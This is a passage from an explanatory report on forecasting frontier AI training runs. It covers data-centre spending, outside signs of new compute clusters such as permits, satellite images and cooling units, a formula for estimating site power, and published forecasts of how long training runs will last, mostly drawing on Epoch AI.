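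Money may also run short. The largest cloud companies spent $156 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Their spending was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in during 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* projects that current trends will continue to 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

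### What outsiders can see before a run starts

A site for a million chips is hard to hide, so an outsider can often tell when a developer will have enough hardware for a run of a given size. The table lists the main signs and roughly how far ahead each one appears. These warning times come mostly from the build times and delays at known sites.

| Sign | Warning before the cluster is ready | What it does not show |
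|---|---|---|
| Power contracts and turbine orders | Two years or more | Whether anyone will build the site, or who will use it |
| Building and air-quality permits | About one to three years | Whether the plans will change |
| Cleared land | 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt | The final size and the kind of chips |
| Finished roof | About five months | Whether power and cooling will be ready |
| Cooling units in place | Six weeks at Colossus 2, almost seven months at Fairwater | Who will use the chips |
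| Chips delivered | A few weeks to three months | Which site or job they are for |
| Company statements | Anything from years to none | What the company means by "operational" |

Free satellite images show cleared land and new buildings roughly every three days, weather permitting, though Epoch AI notes that sharper images are only available now and then. The sharper ones show the cooling equipment, from which Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the power of the computing hardware:

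IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The capacity listed in a permit was almost exactly the same. Estimates of IT power are usually less precise, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

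Permits show things that images can't, such as plans for buildings that no one has started. An air-quality permit lists the backup generators, and their total capacity often matches the site's peak power. Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to peak power at the largest sites, where the backup may cover only part of the load.

Suppose an image from 1 December 2026 shows that the roof of a large building has just been finished. Epoch AI's default assumption is that the chips are first used 150 days after that, which would be the end of April 2027. With three months of tests and rehearsal, a main run could start around 1 August 2027. If it lasted a year, the model would come out between November 2028 and February 2029. If the image instead showed only freshly cleared land, the site might reach a gigawatt at any time between December 2027 and July 2030.

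Such estimates don't show how long a run will last, because the same building could hold one run of a year, four of three months, thousands of experiments or a service for customers. Its users are often secret, and outsiders don't know exactly how much compute some developers have in total. Epoch AI (2026) could only estimate that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

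The public record also has large gaps. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The database mostly covers only the next two to three years. Developers can train across several sites, so the size of a single site does not set a firm limit on a training run.

A year-long run on 100,000 chips might give no outside warning. It would need less than 7% of Colossus 2, and several companies already have that much hardware, so a developer could already have started one without building or announcing anything. Satellite images and permits can therefore help date the earliest possible start of a run only if it needs more chips than anyone has today.

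### Forecasts of run length

Few people have published explicit forecasts of how long training runs will last, and all the forecasts in the table come from Epoch AI or use its data.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Large runs are likely to last less than 14–15 months |
| 2023 | The longest run in 2030 will last about 6.6 months |
| 2025 | Frontier runs will reach a limit of 8.6 months in May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029) |
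| Undated, probably 2025 | On current trends, frontier runs will last a full year around 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036) |

The 2023 forecast comes from *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. Epoch AI's 2022 and 2025 forecasts come from the formula for the longest worthwhile run. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, up from the 1.35 it used in 2025. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the longest worthwhile run falls from 8.6 to 8.0 months. The earliest date in the 2025 interval has already passed, but developers publish too few run lengths for anyone to tell whether runs have stopped getting longer.

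To release a model from a year-long run by the end of 2029, a developer with its own cluster would have to decide on the run by about September 2027, even on the 27-month schedule. A developer that had to spend 24 months building a gigawatt site would have had to decide by September 2026. A model released in 2029 after a year-long run would therefore almost certainly be trained on chips that its developer already has, or at a site already under construction.

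Run length also affects forecasts of power demand, because a year-long run needs a quarter of the power of a three-month run with the same compute. Epoch AI's forecast that the largest runs will draw 4–16 GW by 2030 depends partly on how much longer it expects runs to become.

Public forecasting sites have questions about the size and cost of training runs rather than their duration. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. On Metaculus, *What will the most expensive AI training run be* covers cost, and related questions cover the size of the largest cluster and the compute used. The answers would not show how long a run lasted, because at 40% utilisation a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 289 days on 100,000 H100s but 19 days on the whole of Colossus 2.

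A forecasting question about year-long runs would need a clear definition of a run and a rule for resolving the question if the developer never publishes the dates, which is likely.
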